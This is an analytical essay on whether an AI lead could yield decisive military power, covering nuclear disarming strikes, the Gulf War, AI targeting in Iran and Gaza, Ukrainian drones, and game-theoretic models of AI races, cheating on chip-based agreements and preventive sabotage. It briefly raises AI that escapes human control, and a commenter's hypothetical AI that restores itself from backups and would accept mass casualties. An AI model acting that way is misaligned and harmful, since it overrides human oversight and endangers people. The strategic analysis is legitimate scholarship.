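A state that feared a disarming strike could launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. This would save many of the missiles in its silos if its leaders decided quickly enough. Pimpale quotes Russian and Chinese documents that appear to permit launching on warning. American planners have usually preferred to wait for a confirmed explosion, because nobody can recall a missile after launch.

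Warning systems have been wrong before. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call in the middle of the night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he got a second call saying it was a false alarm.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also worry that a government might protect its nuclear forces by letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch, so that the enemy had fewer messages to intercept, or by ordering its missile trucks to drive faster, which would make accidents more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear systems if they are confident that they can retaliate. An AI lead could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war without giving anyone a usable disarming strike.

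### When the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Analysts have sometimes been too confident that nuclear forces could hide. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most scholars realised, during and after the Cold War. Lieber and Press say in their policy brief for the Belfer Center that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

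Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and those heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was also slow to adapt. The United States used its advantage in the 1980s by adopting a naval strategy that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines, to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005, *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*).

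This history is good evidence against assuming that submarines will always be safe. Winter-Levy accepts the history, but says the advantage never came close to allowing a strike that would have destroyed every Soviet weapon. Such a strike would take more than being able to trail all the submarines some of the time. If ten were at sea and the Navy had a 95% chance of trailing each one at the moment chosen for the strike, it would have only about a 60% chance of trailing all ten, and it would still have to destroy the missiles on land.

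Lieber and Press argue that even a complete disarming strike has become possible. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) describes their 2006 model of an American attack on Russia. They used the same methods Cold War analysts had used to show that such an attack must fail, and found that by then it could destroy the entire Russian arsenal. Pimpale, who draws on their work, considers several of their assumptions optimistic. Russia was also still recovering from the Soviet collapse in 2006, and its warning systems have improved since.

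They concede that many countries, with enough time and motivation, could make their nuclear weapons much more likely to survive. They think the main danger is to countries with small arsenals and limited means, while the strongest powers should still be able to protect their arsenals. This suggests that a country with an AI lead might be able to disarm a weak nuclear state long before it could disarm a strong one.

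### How much certainty is enough?

Nuclear strategists have long disputed whether an attack that destroys 90% of a rival's warheads is nearly a success or a catastrophe. Those who believe in mutual assured destruction think it hardly matters which side has more weapons left, as long as each could still devastate the other. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of Russia's warheads, the remaining 10% could still ruin the United States. On this view, a disarming strike has to be almost certain to succeed, and preparing for one is pointless and dangerous.

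Others favour damage limitation, which aims to reduce the retaliation a rival can inflict, but not to eliminate it. They see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a state that can limit its losses can make more credible threats. Winter-Levy says this has long been US government policy, though it has less support among academics. According to Talmadge (2019), the United States wants to be able to limit the damage if a nuclear war happens, and its preference for damage limitation doesn't mean it intends to start one.

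The choice between these views changes the odds of success even when the weapons stay the same. In the example with 98% destruction and 90% interception, the attacker has a 55% chance of suffering no nuclear explosions, an 88% chance of suffering no more than one, and a 98% chance of suffering no more than two. A leader willing to lose two cities would therefore consider success almost certain, while a leader unwilling to lose any would consider it only slightly more likely than failure.

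Willingness to accept some losses helps an attacker much less if the failures come all at once. In the version with a single submarine, the attacker escapes unharmed 94% of the time and otherwise suffers about ten explosions, so its chance of suffering no more than two is still about 94%.

The dispute has been especially sharp over China, whose arsenal was once small enough that Americans could imagine destroying most of it. In *Should the United States Reject MAD*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) argue that the United States can't preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack and shouldn't try. They think trying would add nothing to deterrence and make escalation in a crisis more likely. In a policy brief, Glaser adds that the attempt would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised Chinese launch.

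Green and Long replied in 2017 that damage limitation was far more technically plausible than this, even in a long arms race, and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. China's later nuclear expansion has made their position harder to defend on numbers alone. Cheap missile defences built with AI would strengthen their case.

Lieber and Press challenge the premise of the "balance of nerves", the theory that resolve matters more than strength. They point out that it assumes each side can devastate the other. If one side could expect to suffer far less, it would have less reason to give way, however determined its rival was. Damage limitation might then bring a state political gains well before it had any chance of a perfect strike.

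How much loss is tolerable also depends on who decides. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may accept more damage than others. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagined an extreme case, in which an AI that could restore itself from backups after a war might accept losing 99% of its side as long as the enemy lost everything. A human government that cared about its citizens would need a far larger lead before attacking.

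### Dominating a rival without attacking its weapons

The leading state might be able to make its rival's nuclear weapons irrelevant without attacking them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. The leading state could build overwhelming conventional forces around a disputed territory, use propaganda to convince the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless, and weaken the rival's industry with plausibly deniable sabotage.

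The essay acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response, since a leader may tolerate a lot and then react violently to a minor insult. If each of 20 demands had a 2% chance of provoking one, the chance that at least one would do so is about a third. AI that predicted or manipulated the rival's leaders could lower the risk, but according to the essay, leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own would probably be much harder to manipulate.

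Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power might get around nuclear weapons, but he thinks the record of coercing nuclear states with economic sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda is extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". AI could strengthen these tools, but the demands that matter most, such as giving up territory or accepting a new government, are also most likely to make the target's nuclear threats believable.

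According to the essay, the strategy would probably work better against some countries than others. The United States could probably not overpower China, which has enough AI to protect itself and use the time that its nuclear weapons give it. Russia could keep its arsenal and still become economically obsolete if the United States and China filled their territory with factories that built more factories. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most exposed, since they have fewer warheads and often depend on a stronger country for essentials, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food.

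The essay's precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, partly because of the cost of an arms race. The collapse supports the idea that a richer rival can outlast a nuclear power, but it is poor evidence that the rival will then control what is left, because Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

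## What has superior technology decided in actual wars?

Nobody has tried to destroy a rival's whole nuclear arsenal, so estimates of the odds of success are largely guesswork. Conventional wars provide better evidence, because states have fought hundreds of them, often with very unequal forces.

### How often the stronger side wins

Political scientists usually compare two states' strength with the capability ratio, which is one state's share of their combined population, industry and armed forces. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the results of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. They used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and its predictions were better by an order of magnitude.

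Some results therefore looked like luck only because strength had been added up poorly. But even a tenfold improvement in prediction can leave most results hard to predict if it starts from almost nothing. The disputes also include minor quarrels, in which a strong state may back down because it doesn't care enough to fight.

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied only wars between very unequal sides. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, he multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces and includes a war if one side's result was at least ten times the other's. The stronger side won 71.5% of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. He counts stalemates as losses for the stronger side, which is reasonable if the question is whether strength lets a state impose its will.

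If a 10 to 1 lead wins 71.5% of the time, the decisiveness parameter, r, in Tullock's formula is about 0.4. Many of the leads were larger than 10 to 1, which would make r lower. But Arreguín-Toft's measure exaggerates leads because it multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a state with just over three times as many of each counts as ten times as strong. If we count that lead as about 3 to 1 instead, r could be as high as 0.8. Neither value of r applies directly to AI, because the measure leaves out technology.

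Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach attacks the enemy's will to fight, for example through guerrilla warfare or the bombing of cities. Arreguín-Toft (2001) found that strong sides won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63% of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public more time to tire of them.

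| Period | Unequal wars that the stronger side won | Unequal wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

Strategy can't explain most of this decline. Strong sides' success rate fell by 39 percentage points. If they had won 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of opposite-approach wars throughout, the changing mix of wars would have lowered it by about 6 points.

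Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that weak states win because they have more at stake. A state fighting for its survival will bear losses that a distant great power won't. Arreguín-Toft objects that this should have been just as true in 1820, so it can't explain the trend either. He also considers the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism, which may have made conquered peoples more willing to die for self-rule. A lead in technology wouldn't necessarily overcome that willingness.

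### The Gulf War of 1991

Leopold Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, notes that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Even the closest published forecast of Gulf War casualties was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

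At the Battle of 73 Easting, an American unit of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Many people concluded that advanced technology had transformed war.

Biddle thinks technology can't by itself explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought mainly in tanks designed in the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had the newest ones. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with those same new tanks nearly always lost to a highly skilled opposing force using simulated Soviet-made tanks.

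On his account, the technology was devastating because the Iraqis made elementary mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand revealed their positions and couldn't stop a modern shell. Their forward observers failed to warn the main force. Many crews seem to have mistaken the opening explosions for an air raid and left their tanks to take cover.

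Researchers recorded the Battle of 73 Easting in enough detail to simulate it on a computer with the mistakes corrected or some of the technology removed. In some simulations, they removed the thermal sights that let American crews see through a sandstorm.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
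| As in 1991 | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the Americans had all their technology, either of the two Iraqi mistakes was enough for them to win with very few losses. When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles. Tullock's formula can't represent this because it gives each side a fixed strength, while the value of the American technology depended on Iraqi mistakes.

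Biddle's simulations cover one battle and are about how heavy the winner's losses would be. The coalition would probably still have freed Kuwait even if it had lost thousands of soldiers. Someone who expects far better AI could also reply that every army makes mistakes, and that a more intelligent attacker would find ones that nobody can exploit today. This is plausible, but the defender can also use AI to look for its own mistakes, and the Iraqis could have corrected the two that mattered most at 73 Easting with only shovels and a one-word radio message.

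A side can also win a lopsided victory without a large technological lead. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points to Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger argues that AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail.

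The coalition achieved its main political aim in 1991 because that aim was limited to freeing Kuwait. It left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Few technological leads have been as clear as the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, yet in those four years the Soviet Union brought most of Eastern Europe under communist rule, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and built its own bomb. The Americans and British defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal, without giving Moscow a nuclear ultimatum.

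The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows what Stalin would have done without it.

Part of the explanation is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Few Americans also wanted another world war so soon after the last. The monopoly ended before the United States had built a large arsenal, so this case is weak evidence about what a state could do with a lasting monopoly.

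The atomic bomb's one apparent political success was helping to end a war that conventional forces had nearly won. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and accepted an occupation that remade its government. But before the attacks, Japan had lost most of its navy, and American bombers had burned many of its cities. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan in the same week as the attacks.

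Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly today would bring victory in everyday international disputes. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. This may be partly because few people believe a threat to destroy a city over a minor dispute.

### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in the first large-scale test of the American military's AI. The military's main targeting tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed for the Pentagon. According to NDTV, Maven's machine-learning models search a live picture of the battlefield, identify objects and give each potential target a confidence score. For confirmed targets, the system suggests weapons and ranks the options for a strike, and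 a person makes the final decision. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Anthropic's model Claude during the war.

The pace of American strikes was very high. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, gives a total of about 6,000 after 13 days. The total passed 11,000 in CENTCOM's 28 March sheet and 13,000 in its 6 April sheet.

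These figures work out to about 460 targets a day for the first 13 days, 310 for the next 16 and 220 for the nine after that. Good targets may have become scarcer, or the United States may have wanted to save ammunition, so the slowdown is poor evidence of how well Maven worked. The figures also don't show how many of the targets mattered.

The defence analyst John Arquilla worries about how little time is left for human judgement. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, published in Noema magazine in August 2026, he calculates that striking 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. The US Air Force eventually wants AI that would let it strike 1,000 an hour. If 1% of targets were mistakes, a force striking 500 a day would hit five wrong ones daily.

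On the first day, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. Arquilla reports that critics blamed an AI system's use of data that predated the school, which opened a decade ago, and he says nobody checked the latest satellite images. NDTV cautions that public reporting hasn't established that AI selected the school as a target.

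Summers argues that such speed can turn a tactical gain into a strategic loss. Even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement. Faster targeting therefore lets a military make more political mistakes in a day, unless its checks also improve.

### What the bombing achieved

The campaign was a military success by most measures. According to LatestLY's *US Iran War Over 13000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the targets had emerged during the fighting, and American forces struck them almost at once. He put American deaths at 13. Iran lost the conventional fight. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said Iran's leaders knew they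 would lose that fight and gave it up from the start.

The political results were much poorer. CENTCOM said it aimed to dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus. It reported damaging or destroying more than 155 Iranian vessels, and Iran lost senior leaders and generals. But the Islamic Republic survived. On 18 November, Rudaw reported that Iran claimed to have struck an American base in Kuwait, its first such claim in nearly three months.

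The United States also failed to obtain unconditional surrender. A Stimson Center commentary calls this failure "one of the most easily predictable outcomes in military history", because the United States used airpower alone and because the war was existential for Iran but optional for the United States. The second reason is Mack's argument about unequal stakes, applied to a war fought using AI.

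President Trump's most consistent aim was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. By late November, talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium. The United States wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and stop enriching, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Iran insisted on keeping the uranium in the country.

The war also gave the United States a new problem. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil shipments, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports in return. An interim deal took effect on 18 June, tankers sailed through the strait again, and the Americans lifted their blockade (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). But by 11 July, Trump had declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to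 continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

In mid-August, WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) reported that the deadline was running out without a full peace agreement. In November, Trump claimed "total control" of the strait, but Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks* reported that Iran was still curtailing shipping and the American blockade was back in force. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to mediate on 26 November, according to Shorouk News.

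Iran could keep ships away with a small remaining force. Suppose that American strikes cut Iran's chance of hitting any one tanker from 10% to 1%. A military planner would consider that a great success, but Iran would still have a 63% chance of hitting at least one of a hundred tankers. Shipowners might reasonably decide to wait. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a similar argument by Schmitt, that Iran needed only a credible threat to shipping, which bombing is poorly suited to removing.

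Arquilla concludes that strategic air power "failed yet again" in Iran, even with AI. His *In Iran, air power fails America once again* had reached the same verdict in April. He compares the war with Korea and Vietnam, where enormous bombing campaigns also failed to bring victory. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. Arquilla thinks AI can help air forces much more in that supporting role.

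His history of bombing campaigns makes Iran weaker evidence about AI than his verdict might suggest. If bombing alone usually failed before anyone had AI, another failure mainly shows that AI didn't make up for a poor strategy.

Schmitt takes a more favourable view of airpower. He argues that the United States failed to exploit the speed and scale of its opening strikes, which gave Iran time to recover and adapt. If he is right, the American advantage may have been large enough for a better result, and the United States wasted it. A less hopeful analysis in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that Iran could succeed without destroying more than the United States did, as long as it made winning seem not worth the trouble to the Americans. It isn't obvious that striking more targets would have changed that.

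### What one war can show about AI

Suppose that bombing without AI had a 10% chance of achieving America's political aims in Iran, and that AI raised this to 30%. The campaign would still fail 70% of the time. If an observer initially thought it equally likely that AI tripled the chance of success or made no difference, then after seeing the campaign fail, they should still think there is a 44% chance that AI tripled it.

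If the observer had instead been undecided between AI making no difference and AI raising the chance of success to 99%, the same failure should reduce the probability they give the second possibility to about 1%. One war can therefore count heavily against the claim that a particular AI advantage guaranteed victory, while hardly affecting the claim that it improved the odds.

AI's contribution to the military success is just as hard to isolate. The United States had a far stronger air force than Iran, with or without Maven, and the 1991 coalition crippled Iraq's air defences quickly without modern AI. A fair comparison would use the same aircraft and weapons against the same enemy, with AI available for only some of the strikes. Even then, researchers would have to know which targets human analysts would have found without AI.

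### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better place to look for such comparisons because its forces have used huge numbers of similar drones with and without AI. When radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, AI can take over. Arquilla describes how Ukrainian operators now often guide several drones to the battle area and pick out targets, then leave the final attack to AI.

Suppose that under heavy jamming one drone in five hits its target, and AI guidance raises this to three in five. Ukraine would need about 5 drones instead of 15 for every three hits. For an army with more drones than trained operators, this reduction could matter more than a better warhead.

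Such an advantage is unlikely to last at full strength, so hit rates from one month may be a poor guide to the next. Weisiger notes that as drones became more important, both sides invested in targeted jamming and simple netting. AI guidance helps a drone survive jamming, but a net will stop it whether a person or an AI is steering. Firepower is also so heavy that no system survives for long, which means the rate at which factories can replace drones limits what AI can do with them.

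Arquilla credits AI-guided drones with helping to hold back a much larger Russian force. He says the Russians gained less ground per day in the year to August 2026 than the British did at the Somme in 1916. Mines, artillery and drones without AI also slowed the Russians, so their slow pace doesn't measure what AI added.

In The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*, two US Air Force majors, Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm, point out that neither side in Ukraine had gained a decisive advantage from AI and that the war had become one of attrition. They expect industrial capacity and the willingness to bear losses to matter more in future wars between major powers. Their argument fits Ukraine well, but the two sides there have comparable AI, so the stalemate can't show what would happen if one side had a large lead or if only one had AI.

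Drones have so far helped Ukraine survive as an independent state, which Russia set out to prevent. They haven't enabled Ukraine to recover all its territory or force Russia to make peace. AI may help a state avoid defeat long before it helps that state impose terms on its enemy.

### Targeting in Gaza

Israel's targeting systems in Gaza worked on an even larger scale for the size of the territory. Habsora ("the Gospel") recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender identified people. NDTV cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, analysts received reports from both systems, and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm a strike.

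Eyal Zamir, then the director-general of Israel's defence ministry, called AI a "complete game-changer" for attacking targets. It removed a bottleneck, because human analysts would have needed far longer to assemble a list as long as Lavender's. But if a tenth of Lavender's identifications had been wrong, it would have marked 3,700 people who weren't fighters. Arquilla says that AI-guided bombing in Gaza led to tens of thousands of innocent deaths and blames human supervisors' tendency to defer to the machine.

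Israel's stated aims included freeing the hostages and destroying Hamas's ability to fight and govern. The last living hostages came home in October 2025 through a negotiated ceasefire, when Hamas was badly weakened but still armed. Israeli military pressure may have made that deal possible, but Hamas had not surrendered after two years of war against an overwhelmingly superior military, despite having no air force and nowhere to retreat.

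### Larger leads

People who expect AI to be decisive can reply that none of these wars tested the kind of lead they have in mind, in which AI does most scientific and engineering work and produces decades of military progress in a few years. American and Israeli AI mostly sped up the search for targets in a conventional war. Iran had little comparable AI, so the gap was wide, but the American and Israeli systems still couldn't do very much.

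This is a good reason not to treat Iran as a test case for superintelligence. A much better AI might find nearly every missile launcher along the Strait of Hormuz, and cheap robotic ships could escort tankers or clear mines. It is less clear how much AI would help against a government that would rather endure bombing than surrender.

Weisiger argues that the political obstacles would remain even after a decisive battlefield victory, as they did in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also doubts that AI could write messages persuasive enough to turn people against their core interests. If people suspected that any message favourable to the occupier came from its AI, propaganda might even strengthen nationalist resistance.

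Cheap robots might greatly weaken Mack's explanation for the victories of weak states. Soldiers' deaths and the expense of occupation helped to exhaust American patience. A state that could police a country with machines might stay indefinitely, even if it cared much less about the outcome than the people it ruled did.

Colonial history also partly supports the idea of a decisive lead. The stronger side won 88% of very unequal wars in the first half of the nineteenth century, when artillery, modern firearms and ocean-going navies gave some of the stronger sides enormous advantages. European empires then ruled many defeated peoples for generations, often with small garrisons and help from local allies. Those empires are better precedents for lasting control than the Gulf War, although they eventually lost that control as weapons and nationalist ideas spread.

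The size of a lead also depends on the opponent. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armed forces and those unprepared for modern war, but he expects AGI to bring smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks it. If he is right, even a quick American victory over Iran would have been weak evidence of how a war with China would go.

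## How should rivals act when a lead offers odds, not certainty?

Governments have to choose now between racing, bargaining and attacking, before a war has shown how much a large AI lead helps. A small difference in the odds can change which choice is best.

### When would a first strike pay?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of acting. If waiting is safe, a strike pays only when the prize is worth more than

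(I + (1 − p)D) / p

The table sets I at 1 and D at 1,000.

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Prize needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 430 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

If a strike has a 90% chance of working, the prize has to be worth more than a tenth of the damage the attacker is risking. At 99.9%, the prize only has to be worth about twice the resources the strike uses. So a leader who is certain a strike will work might consider one over disputes that would never tempt a leader who put the odds at 90%.

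The condition also holds only if waiting is safe. If the attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival will strike first and do the same damage, the prize it needs at 90% falls from 112 to about 57. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of the other makes an attack more likely.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow an AI race

Tan argues that this kind of restraint fails in a race to AGI. The main danger there is that someone deploys an AI system that escapes human control, which would be a disaster for both sides. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy a system with the same chance of disaster. The expected damage is then the same whether the state acts or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the winner takes everything, the state should go first for any prize worth more than I / p, where p is now the chance that the AI is safe.

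With the same costs as before and a 90% chance of safe AI, states will race if the prize exceeds 1.1, but deploying the AI is worth the risk in its own right only if the prize exceeds 112. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because states in it will race even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody deployed anything. A worse potential disaster widens the region by raising the upper limit while leaving the lower one unchanged.

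The weak point is the assumption that holding back doesn't reduce the risk at all. In Tan's formula, the chance of safe AI after t months of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.1, the chance reaches 90% after 23 months, and another seven months of research would halve the remaining risk to 5%. If the rival needs those seven months before it can deploy, holding back avoids an expected loss of 50, and the state prefers to go first only if the prize exceeds about 57.

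A chance that the rival will also hold back has a similar effect. A 10% chance raises the prize needed from 1.1 to about 12. The damage cancels out completely only when the rival is equally close to deploying and certain to go ahead.

Tan partly accepts this when discussing inspections. If inspectors could confirm that a rival was far from deploying, the leader could concentrate on safety. But near the end of the race, a trailing competitor that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

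When states distrust each other's AI, a larger potential disaster can also give them more reason to hurry. A state that believes its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 89% expects to avoid a loss of 10 by going first, so it would deploy even if there were no prize. Both states can believe this about each other. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten states into slowing down. Tan suggests an agreement to share the prize as one remedy. In the earlier example, where each state's AI had a 90% chance of being safe, the loser would have to get almost half the prize to keep either state from deploying sooner than was good for the two of them together.

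Tan discusses a more optimistic model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from uncontrolled AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The states in that model have yet to decide whether to race, while those in Tan's are already racing and expect each other to continue. If both models are right, an agreement is much easier to reach before a race begins.

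### How long could a cheat stay hidden?

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would also have to hold even if rivals were tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider attaching a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what work a chip had done, or block work that broke the rules.

In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an unrestricted race is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance of catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat would win the race, cheating doesn't pay as long as

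W × (1 − d) × q < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, victory is worth 1.5 times as much as complying with the agreement (W = 1.5), and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (d = 10%). If cheating guaranteed victory, it would be worth 1.35, compared with 1 for complying, and the agreement would collapse. If cheating gave only a 70% chance of victory, it would be worth about 0.95, and both states would do better to comply. The break-even chance is 74%. By the same formula, if the risk of catastrophe were above a third, even guaranteed victory wouldn't make cheating worthwhile.

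The cheat's chance of winning, q, depends heavily on how quickly the other side notices. If it notices at once, the race starts roughly level and q is close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie don't calculate how q rises with delay, but Tullock's formula gives a rough estimate. The table shows how long a cheat would have to stay hidden to reach a 74% chance, if the two states began with equal strength and the honest one gained none in the meantime.

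| Decisiveness (r) | Cheat's strength doubles every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 days | 46 days |
| 2 | 92 days | 23 days |
| 5 | 37 days | 9 days |

Inspectors who need half a year to find a secret data centre would therefore be barely fast enough in the easiest case and far too slow in the hardest. They would be better at catching mass tampering in chip factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished chips, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one chip from a tampered batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance with a batch of 5,000.

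Chips that only report violations leave both sides with plenty of unrestricted computing power, so a broken agreement could lead to a very fast race. Chips that block forbidden work avoid this problem, but a state that found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

Aarne and Petrie recognise that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the break-even chance would fall from 74% to 61%, so states that could tolerate defeat would be more tempted to cheat.

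A state that is well ahead may also refuse to sign the agreement. With an 80% chance of winning the race, it would do slightly better outside the agreement, unless it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above 17% or its rival offered concessions.

### Attacking before the leader gets too far ahead

A laggard may attack because it fears a decisive lead, even if it doubts that one is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this choice. Suppose the laggard would lose 30 units from a preventive war and 100 from domination by the leader. It should attack once it puts the chance of domination above 30%, the ratio of the two losses.

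A rival could pass that threshold even if it were unsure about every part of the threat. If it saw a 60% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would get one and an 80% chance that the leader would use it, the combined chance would be about 34%.

This model assumes that a preventive attack always stops the leader. If an attack worked only half the time, the laggard would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 60%. An AI programme spread over many sites, with copies of its models in several places, might therefore deter an attack better than one that depends on a single huge data centre.

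Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence based on the fear of attack, called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to build superintelligence could expect rivals to sabotage the project secretly, then attack its computers openly and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every major power expected this, none would try. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the three argue that sabotage would cost much less than an all-out race and be less likely to fail.

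Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence by sabotage could last. Attacks on data centres can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips, so in time a state could build dangerous AI without a large data centre. Deterrence also has to work year after year. If a rival had a 90% chance of stopping the leader each year, its chance of stopping it five years in a row would be only 59%.

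AI may also help companies protect their systems so well that secret sabotage stops working. States would then have to rely on threats to bomb data centres, and a government might fire missiles at one because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't believe in it. A leader who thinks AI is an ordinary technology may ignore a warning that a rival considers unmistakable.

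Supporters can answer that states will have reasons to sabotage each other with or without the policy. Patell and Guest quote a later argument by Hendrycks and Khoja that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an open race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether mutual sabotage would raise it more, but they think sabotage might at least allow more time for safety research and diplomacy.

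Estimates of how likely a preventive attack is vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and RAND's Burdette and colleagues at the low one. Part of the gap may come from the odds of success. A state that could cripple a rival's AI programme by hacking a few machines faces a much easier choice than one that would have to bomb a nuclear power and might still fail.

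### Can a leader promise not to use its lead?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. The reassurance wouldn't have to remove every doubt. In the example above, if the chance that the leader would use its lead fell from 80% to 70%, the overall chance of domination would drop to 29%, just below the level at which the laggard attacks.

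A promise like this is hard to believe because a state with a decisive lead would have so much to gain by breaking it. A future government might also want different things, or the same government might change its mind once domination became easy. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason to spend it, to gain time to finish preparing.

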